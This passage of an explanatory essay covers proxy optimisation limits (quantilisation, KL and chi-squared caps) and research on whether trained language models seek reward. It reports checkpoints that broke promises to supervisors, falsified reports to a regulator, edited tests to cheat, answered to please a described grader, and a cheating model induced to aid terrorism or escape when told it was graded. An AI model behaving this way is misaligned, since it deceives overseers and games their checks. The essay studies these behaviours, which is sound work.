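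The scores have no natural units, and once Bakshi and Bose put the true reward on the same scale, the threshold becomes a correlation of zero. This matches the threshold in the covariance condition for language-model training. The theorem also shows how far to search when the correlation is positive.

In the practical version, a person ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals to estimate the correlation. If the reward model orders a share c of them the same way, the estimate is sin(π(c − ½)), which is 0.31 for 60 per cent agreement and zero for 50 per cent. With pairs ranked by true reward, the robot completed every drawer and plate run, and with the human-label model the rule prescribed no search. But the planner earned only 86 to 94 per cent of the cloned policy's reward on those two tasks. Even with equal weights it averages noisy plans, which lowers the reward slightly, so running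 the cloned policy alone would have been better.

The rule also depends on who ranks the pairs. The drawer opened in all 10 runs when one author ranked them, but in only 5 of 10 when the ranking was done by the author whose labels had trained the reward model. Correcting for ties raised the 5 to 10, but no such correction can detect a mistake that the labeller and the model share.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) proposes a similar fallback for language models. The method picks the n whose improvement over the base policy has the highest lower confidence bound, and returns to n = 1 if the data don't support any improvement.

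### Quantilisation

A designer who can't estimate the errors can instead cap how far the search may depart from the base policy. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one such cap, called *quantilisation*. A quantiliser ranks the base policy's actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the base policy takes them. Choosing at random among the best 64 of 256 plans is quantilisation with q = ¼.

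If the base policy takes action x with probability b(x), the quantiliser takes it with probability p(x) of at most b(x)/q. Let c(x) be a cost that the proxy leaves out, and that is never negative. Then

expected cost = Σ p(x) c(x) ≤ Σ b(x) c(x) / q = (base policy's expected cost) / q.

With q = 0.01 and a base cost of 0.001, the expected cost is at most 0.1. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly. But if the cost is a disaster that the base policy causes one time in a thousand, the bound allows it as often as one time in ten.

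Best-of-n satisfies the same bound with n in place of 1/q, because it never makes an output more than n times as likely. Quantilisation achieves higher scores under the same limit. With a limit of 100, its average score percentile is 99.5, compared with 99.0 for best-of-n. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that Taylor proved quantilisation is optimal among strategies that stay within this bound.

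A quantiliser's guarantee depends on costs never being negative. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if the proxy can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only exact imitation of the base policy has a guarantee. This is because the base policy's hidden benefits may offset its hidden costs, and a quantiliser can keep the costs while losing the benefits.

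Repeated use also weakens the bound. A quantiliser with q = ½ at most doubles an action's probability, but over 20 decisions it can make a given sequence of actions about a million times as likely. A robot that replans 150 times in an episode would soon have no useful bound on the whole episode.

Carey tested quantilisers that learned from recorded play of three simple games with misleading proxies, such as rewarding a hopping robot for leaning forward. The quantilisers did better than agents trained to maximise the proxy in all three games. A quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Theory offered a guarantee for one of those two games but not for hopping, so the results support avoiding full optimisation more than they support the guarantee.

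### What a cap on KL divergence allows

Even under a tight limit on KL divergence, a policy can make a rare output vastly more common. Kwa and colleagues use this to prove that when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy scores with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

Suppose the error is independent of the goal and exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. A new policy gives outputs with errors above t a total probability of 10/t and otherwise behaves as before:

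| t | Base probability of such outputs | New probability | Rise in average score | KL (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 15 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 0.02 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The average score rises by 15 in every row, although the errors have a standard deviation of only 0.87. The average goal value doesn't change. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, but here the goal only fails to improve. A tiny divergence limits the harm to many goals. If the goal value lies between 0 and 1, no policy within 0.0003 nats of the base policy can lower its average by more than about 0.012. Serious harm at that distance requires rare outputs that do enormous damage.

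The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Training would be very unlikely to ever sample an output with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸, and Kwa and colleagues expect score and divergence to grow together more often. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough can raise the goal's value to any level.

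They are more worried about a fixed cap on divergence. Once a policy earns a very high score from occasional cheating, it can stay under the cap either by cheating less often or by letting its ordinary answers fall back towards the base policy's quality. The second lowers its score far less. This argument comes from an informal model, not a proof. An upper limit on the reward would prevent the problem, but it would also remove a trading program's incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

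### Why chi-squared does better

Chi-squared divergence, in the last column of the table, moves in the opposite direction to KL. It averages the squared relative change in each output's probability, weighted by the base policy, so it becomes large when a policy makes a very rare output much more common. Capping it at 1 would rule out all three policies. By the inequality from the planner study, the cap would also limit the rise in the average error to 0.87.

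*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) had used a similar inequality for language models. A reward model's average error on a new policy's answers has a limit that depends on its accuracy on the base policy's answers and the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. KL divergence gives no such limit in general. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the penalty has strength β, a KL penalty can let an answer become up to exp(R/β) times as likely as under the base policy, compared with roughly 1 + R/β times for a chi-squared penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

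One of their examples shows what this does to the goal. The base policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers have a probability of 0.005 each, and one is worth 1 and the other 0. All other answers are worth 0. With 100 comparisons there is about a 13 per cent chance that the data contain neither rare answer, and the reward model may then confuse the two. In that case, with β = 0.1, the results are:

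| Policy | Probability of the decent answer | Probability of the overrated answer | Average goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared and KL penalties | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

With the KL penalty alone, the policy ends up worse than it started. More than doubling β would bring it to about 0.42, so at this size much of the damage comes from a poor choice of β. Huang and colleagues prove that the disadvantage grows with more data, and that no β does well in a harder version of the example.

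The inequality gives no guarantee if the errors are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite. In the robot experiments, chi-squared weights gave about the same true reward as exponential ones at the same KL divergence, so they helped mainly by keeping that divergence smaller. At T = 0.01 with human labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 10 runs with chi-squared weights too. The penalty has to be strong enough for the errors present, and choosing its strength requires some evidence about them.

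### What every cap takes for granted

All these guarantees are relative to the base policy. A quantiliser built on a careless base policy may be up to 1/q times as harmful as that policy, and a policy close to a harmful one is probably harmful too. The guarantees also assume that the harm done by the base policy stays the same once the cap is in use.

People who learn of a cap can break that assumption. Suppose an education authority copies the methods of a school picked at random from the top 1 per cent by test results. If one school in 1,000 gets its results through harmful drilling, the chance of copying such a school is at most 10 per cent. If the wish to be chosen leads one in 20 schools to drill its pupils, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 500 per cent, so it no longer limits the risk. The authority is using its proxy no more strongly than before, but the schools, like the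 loan applicants in Frankel and Kartik's model, have changed what the proxy measures.

Defenders of quantilisation can reply that a relative guarantee is the best available against costs that nobody can specify. Carey restates Taylor's proof that a strategy could have unlimited hidden costs if it includes even one action the base policy never takes. If the base policy is ordinary human behaviour, whose risks people know from long experience, the guarantee at least bounds the unknown cost relative to a familiar one.

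MIRI also answers the objection that a system told to do well enough might build another system that maximises the proxy. If people almost never do this, it is rare in the base policy, and a quantiliser will rarely do it either. This argument covers the system's own choices, but not schools or loan applicants who change their behaviour when they learn of the rule.

A designer can deal with a changing situation by collecting new evidence while the proxy is in use. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 drawer labels on episodes that the planner had produced, hard search scored 834 instead of 504. The drawer's physics stayed the same while they gathered those labels, whereas applicants who respond to each new rule would change their behaviour. In the Kenyan simulations, repeated re-estimation eventually made the predictions worse.

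## Whether a trained model aims at its grader

A cap on search gives little protection when schools or loan applicants change their behaviour because they know the rule. Most of the machine-learning cases so far involved no such reaction. But a language model can learn from its training data how developers score models, and reason about who will score its next answer. If it uses this knowledge to pursue a high score, it resembles an applicant who games a credit score, and the economists' results may apply to it.

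### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training doesn't normally produce a model that aims at reward. Reward changes a network's parameters so that the computations that led to it become more influential. This can happen without the network aiming at reward or even having a concept of it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a circuit that makes an AI grab trash when trash is near. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit and produces an AI that grabs trash.

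Turner also argued that if reward always became the learner's aim, a learning algorithm could force anyone to become a drug addict. Someone who foresees addiction can refuse the first dose, so the drug never reinforces the habit. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the algorithm keeps updating its estimates for every state, including those a real agent would avoid. Critics replied that people aren't purely products of reinforcement learning, so their behaviour reveals little about trained models.

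Those who hold the opposing view accept Turner's account of how reward works, but expect a different result in capable models. Redwood Research notes that one circuit in a network might favour any action that the AI believes will earn high reward. Training would strengthen this circuit too, as long as those beliefs were accurate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model, such as a reward model or a set of automatic tests. A reward-seeking model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

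A model produced by selection can also react to its measure as an agent would, if selection favoured that behaviour.

### The announcement test

Suppose a model writes long answers because its reward model gave them higher scores. The developer switches to a reward model that gives short answers higher scores and lets the model learn about the change, but doesn't train it on the new scores. If the model aims at high scores, it will start writing short answers, whereas if it has only acquired a habit, it will keep writing long ones until further training changes that. The disclosed rules in Kenya tested people in a similar way, and firms that react to news of a tax change, as in the Lucas critique, would also pass this test.

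A change in behaviour doesn't prove that the model is seeking reward, because a helpful model might take the new scores as evidence that users prefer short answers. To separate these explanations, researchers have to tell the model that the grader rewards the opposite of what its users or developers want.

A model may aim at its grader in some kinds of behaviour and not in others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a distinction that the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist draws between reflexes and goal-seeking. Claude, Anthropic's language model, may keep using a clickbait style however often a user objects, presumably because human raters once scored that style highly. On this account, the style is a reflex produced by selection alone. Elaborate cheating on benchmarks takes planning, and Nostalgebraist suspects that it appears only where it helps the model score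 well, which would make it a response to being graded.

### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, applied a version of this test to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They used four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run that trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

The researchers told the model about the grader through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the text of invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat some claim as true. They chose this over describing the grader in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the description or recognise a test. About 4,600 documents described what each party rewarded or preferred, but they did not show AI models acting on it, so the model could not simply copy the behaviour.

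The first claims were about three choices in programming style: whether to build a list with a compact "comprehension" or a loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. The documents attributed opposite preferences to two of four parties: the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law.

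For each pair of parties, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the checkpoint. One copy learned, for example, that the grader wanted comprehensions and users wanted loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure of siding with the grader is

grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader wants them) − (share of comprehensions when the grader wants loops).

If the two shares were 80 and 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap. Covering every combination of six pairs of parties, three matters of style and two directions required 36 copies of each checkpoint.

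Earlier experiments show why the documents had to set two parties against each other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a model that Højmark and colleagues trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading only that European law required comprehensions, the model inferred that the leadership must want to obey the law, and wrote comprehensions. When the researchers tested one party at a time, the model seemed to respond about equally to all of them.

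Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the late checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents of every kind. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short programming problems and on a task that involved a promise, but smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks that Højmark and colleagues examined closely.

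### Honesty that depends on the grader

They then replaced style with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in about 300 attempts per figure:

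| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column divides the odds of breaking the promise in one condition by the odds in the other. The belief about the grader roughly doubled those odds early in training and multiplied them by 68 late in training. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

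Before seeing any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finishing. The documents' main effect was therefore to make the other copy honest. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model much more honest, probably because they all discussed honesty. Training changed how much the model's honesty depended on who wanted it to be honest.

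This is good evidence against the view that the late checkpoint had learned only fixed habits. Højmark and colleagues never scored the copies on honesty, so selection for honest or dishonest answers during the fine-tuning can't explain the difference between the copies. Turner's argument still holds as an account of how training works, and perhaps of the early checkpoint, but it is a poor basis for assuming that a heavily trained model won't react to its measure.

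The test can't identify the model's final goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take seriously several related motivations that carry different risks. A model whose final goal is reward and one trying to protect its current goals from further training could both follow the grader in the test, then behave differently once nobody could retrain them.

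### Does the method measure what it should?

Nobody knows what o3 was aiming at, so Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose aims they had set. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified the favoured party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its training, because it had learned its role least firmly and the original model already leaned towards the grader.

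They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. In the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was much larger in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, and somewhat larger in the cheating version of Kimi K2.5:

| Model | Grader gap, original | Grader gap, trained to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
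| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had learned something broader than one trick. Redwood Research separately got the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned the cheating more deeply, which is consistent with the difference between the gaps.

The method still has serious limits. The evidence for a rise over training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. The parties did not include every possible influence on the model, such as OpenAI's published rules for its behaviour. The fine-tuning might also have changed the copies in ways that nobody checked. Differences in how convincing the documents were could exaggerate one party's influence at a single checkpoint, though they can't easily explain why that influence grew during training.

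A test that finds no reward-seeking is particularly hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the training method many times before they got reliable results, and on some tasks the models rarely recalled what they had learned. A more capable model might also notice that somebody had implanted the belief and hide its real preference.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports the main contrary result. It repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning of this kind may not always produce reward-seeking, or the documents may have worked less well on Olmo. Either way, the result rules out treating o3's behaviour as typical of every model trained this way.

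The newest models also cheat less often. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a December 2026 benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1 per cent. This is progress, but a model that aims to do the task and a reward-seeker that expects the grader to punish cheating would both be expected to cheat rarely. An announcement test could separate the two, because it changes what the model expects of the grader.

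### How varied training could favour reward-seeking

The covariance formula for language-model training applies to any trait of an answer, including reasoning about the grader. If s is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, then under exact reweighting

dE[s]/dλ = Cov(s, R) = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀),

where p is the share of answers with the trait, and R₁ and R₀ are the average rewards with and without it. A trait spreads if answers that have it earn more on average, even if the trait itself does nothing to earn the reward.

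*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates changes in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. In a small artificial problem with 512 prompts and 16 actions for each, the reward depended on a hidden quality of the actions and never on their traits. Traits positively correlated with reward still became more common during training, and negatively correlated ones became rarer.

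*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments about these changes that have so far been mostly verbal. The online essay *Physics of RL* argues, for example, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

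A rough calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 training attempts, divided equally between environments. In each environment, the model starts with a habit that earns reward only there, and uses it in 10 per cent of attempts. In 0.1 per cent of attempts, it works out what the grader rewards and does that, which earns reward in every environment.

| Environments | Attempts in each | Rewards for each local habit | Rewards for working out what the grader wants |
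|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

The table counts rewards at the starting rates, before learning changes them. With 10 environments, training reinforces each local habit ten times as often as the general strategy. With 1,000, it reinforces the general strategy ten times as often as each local habit. If the general strategy started out ten times rarer, it would need ten times as many environments to be reinforced equally often. In the more careful toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety can also make reward-seeking dominate, even when it is initially very unlikely. On logarithmic axes, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line, as it is in this count.

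The count assumes that a success in one environment strengthens the same strategy in all the others. It also omits another strategy that works in many environments, trying to do what the developer intended, which is probably far more common at the start. Variety favours reward-seeking over this strategy only if some graders reward something other than what the developer intended. The effect of adding varied tasks may therefore depend on whether their graders are accurate.

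Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* presents a model in which strategies that are common before reinforcement learning tend to become even more common during it. Earlier training can therefore influence which general strategy becomes dominant.

Some evidence suggests that varied training can strengthen good behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI wrote realistic conversations about health, law, engineering and other fields to test traits such as truthfulness and concern for human welfare, and mixed a small amount of this material into a model's normal reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models…*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception and reward hacking, among other things. This counts against the idea that broad reinforcement learning must make models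 worse. It is weaker evidence about the model's aims, because a reward-seeker could also do well on a benchmark if it recognised that somebody was grading it.

The o3 results can't show whether task variety was the cause, because Højmark and colleagues compared early and late checkpoints from one run, not runs of equal size with different mixtures of tasks.

### What a small budget leaves out

If a model already aims at its grader, telling it about a new measure may change its behaviour without any training on that measure. In one test, Højmark and colleagues asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, but across their tests of this kind, two of the o3 checkpoints took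 actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of attempts.

In an Anthropic study by Qi and colleagues (August 2026), which Astral Codex Ten describes, researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, and it learned to cheat on graded tasks. Like the ordinary version, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

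Describing the grader in a prompt can also have the opposite effect. When a prompt described a grader whose criteria conflicted with users' wishes, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users wanted. Højmark and colleagues had used fine-tuning to avoid this problem, so their largest effects come from training on thousands of documents, not from a sentence in a prompt.

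The usual KL budget doesn't count a reaction of this kind, because it compares the trained policy with the base policy on the same prompts. Adding a sentence about the grader to the prompt changes no parameters, so the policy remains 0 nats from its base policy however much its answers change. The change in answers can still be large. An increase from 9 to 87 per cent in the chance of breaking a promise is a divergence of 1.7 nats on that single choice, close to the 1.84 nats of best-of-16. The early checkpoint's increase from 24 to 40 per cent is only 0.06 nats.

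The earlier analysis of best-of-n selection also assumed that the candidates would be the same whether or not anyone scored them. If the prompt includes the scoring rules, a reward-seeking model may write every candidate to satisfy the scorer. In that case, even a developer who generates only one answer is no longer sampling from the original distribution.

A short training run may also have a larger effect on a model that already seeks reward. Such a model needs only enough evidence to work out what the new grader rewards, and can then apply this to tasks it has not yet practised. Without that aim, a model has to build up a new habit from the answers that happen to earn reward. The o3 results make this faster adaptation plausible, although Højmark and colleagues did not measure how quickly their checkpoints adapted to a new reward.

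A developer who fine-tunes a late checkpoint for a few steps would start with whatever aims the earlier training had produced. The fine-tuning budget would look small because it leaves out that earlier training. Reward-seeking grew during the original run, so stopping that run sooner might have left less of it, but limiting later fine-tuning can't undo it.

Keeping the measure secret offers only partial protection. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya reported that reasoning about oversight and grading became more common over the o3 training run, without prompting. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to suit. The secret rule in Kenya worked largely because people guessed badly, and a model that has seen thousands of graders may guess better.

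Economists can calculate how far to reduce the weight on a loan applicant's score because applicants game the score less as its weight falls. The same remedy would work on a reward-seeking model only if the model reacted less to a measure with less weight. Højmark and colleagues taught their models opposite preferences but did not vary the size of the reward, so their results don't show whether the reaction would shrink in proportion or stay just as strong.
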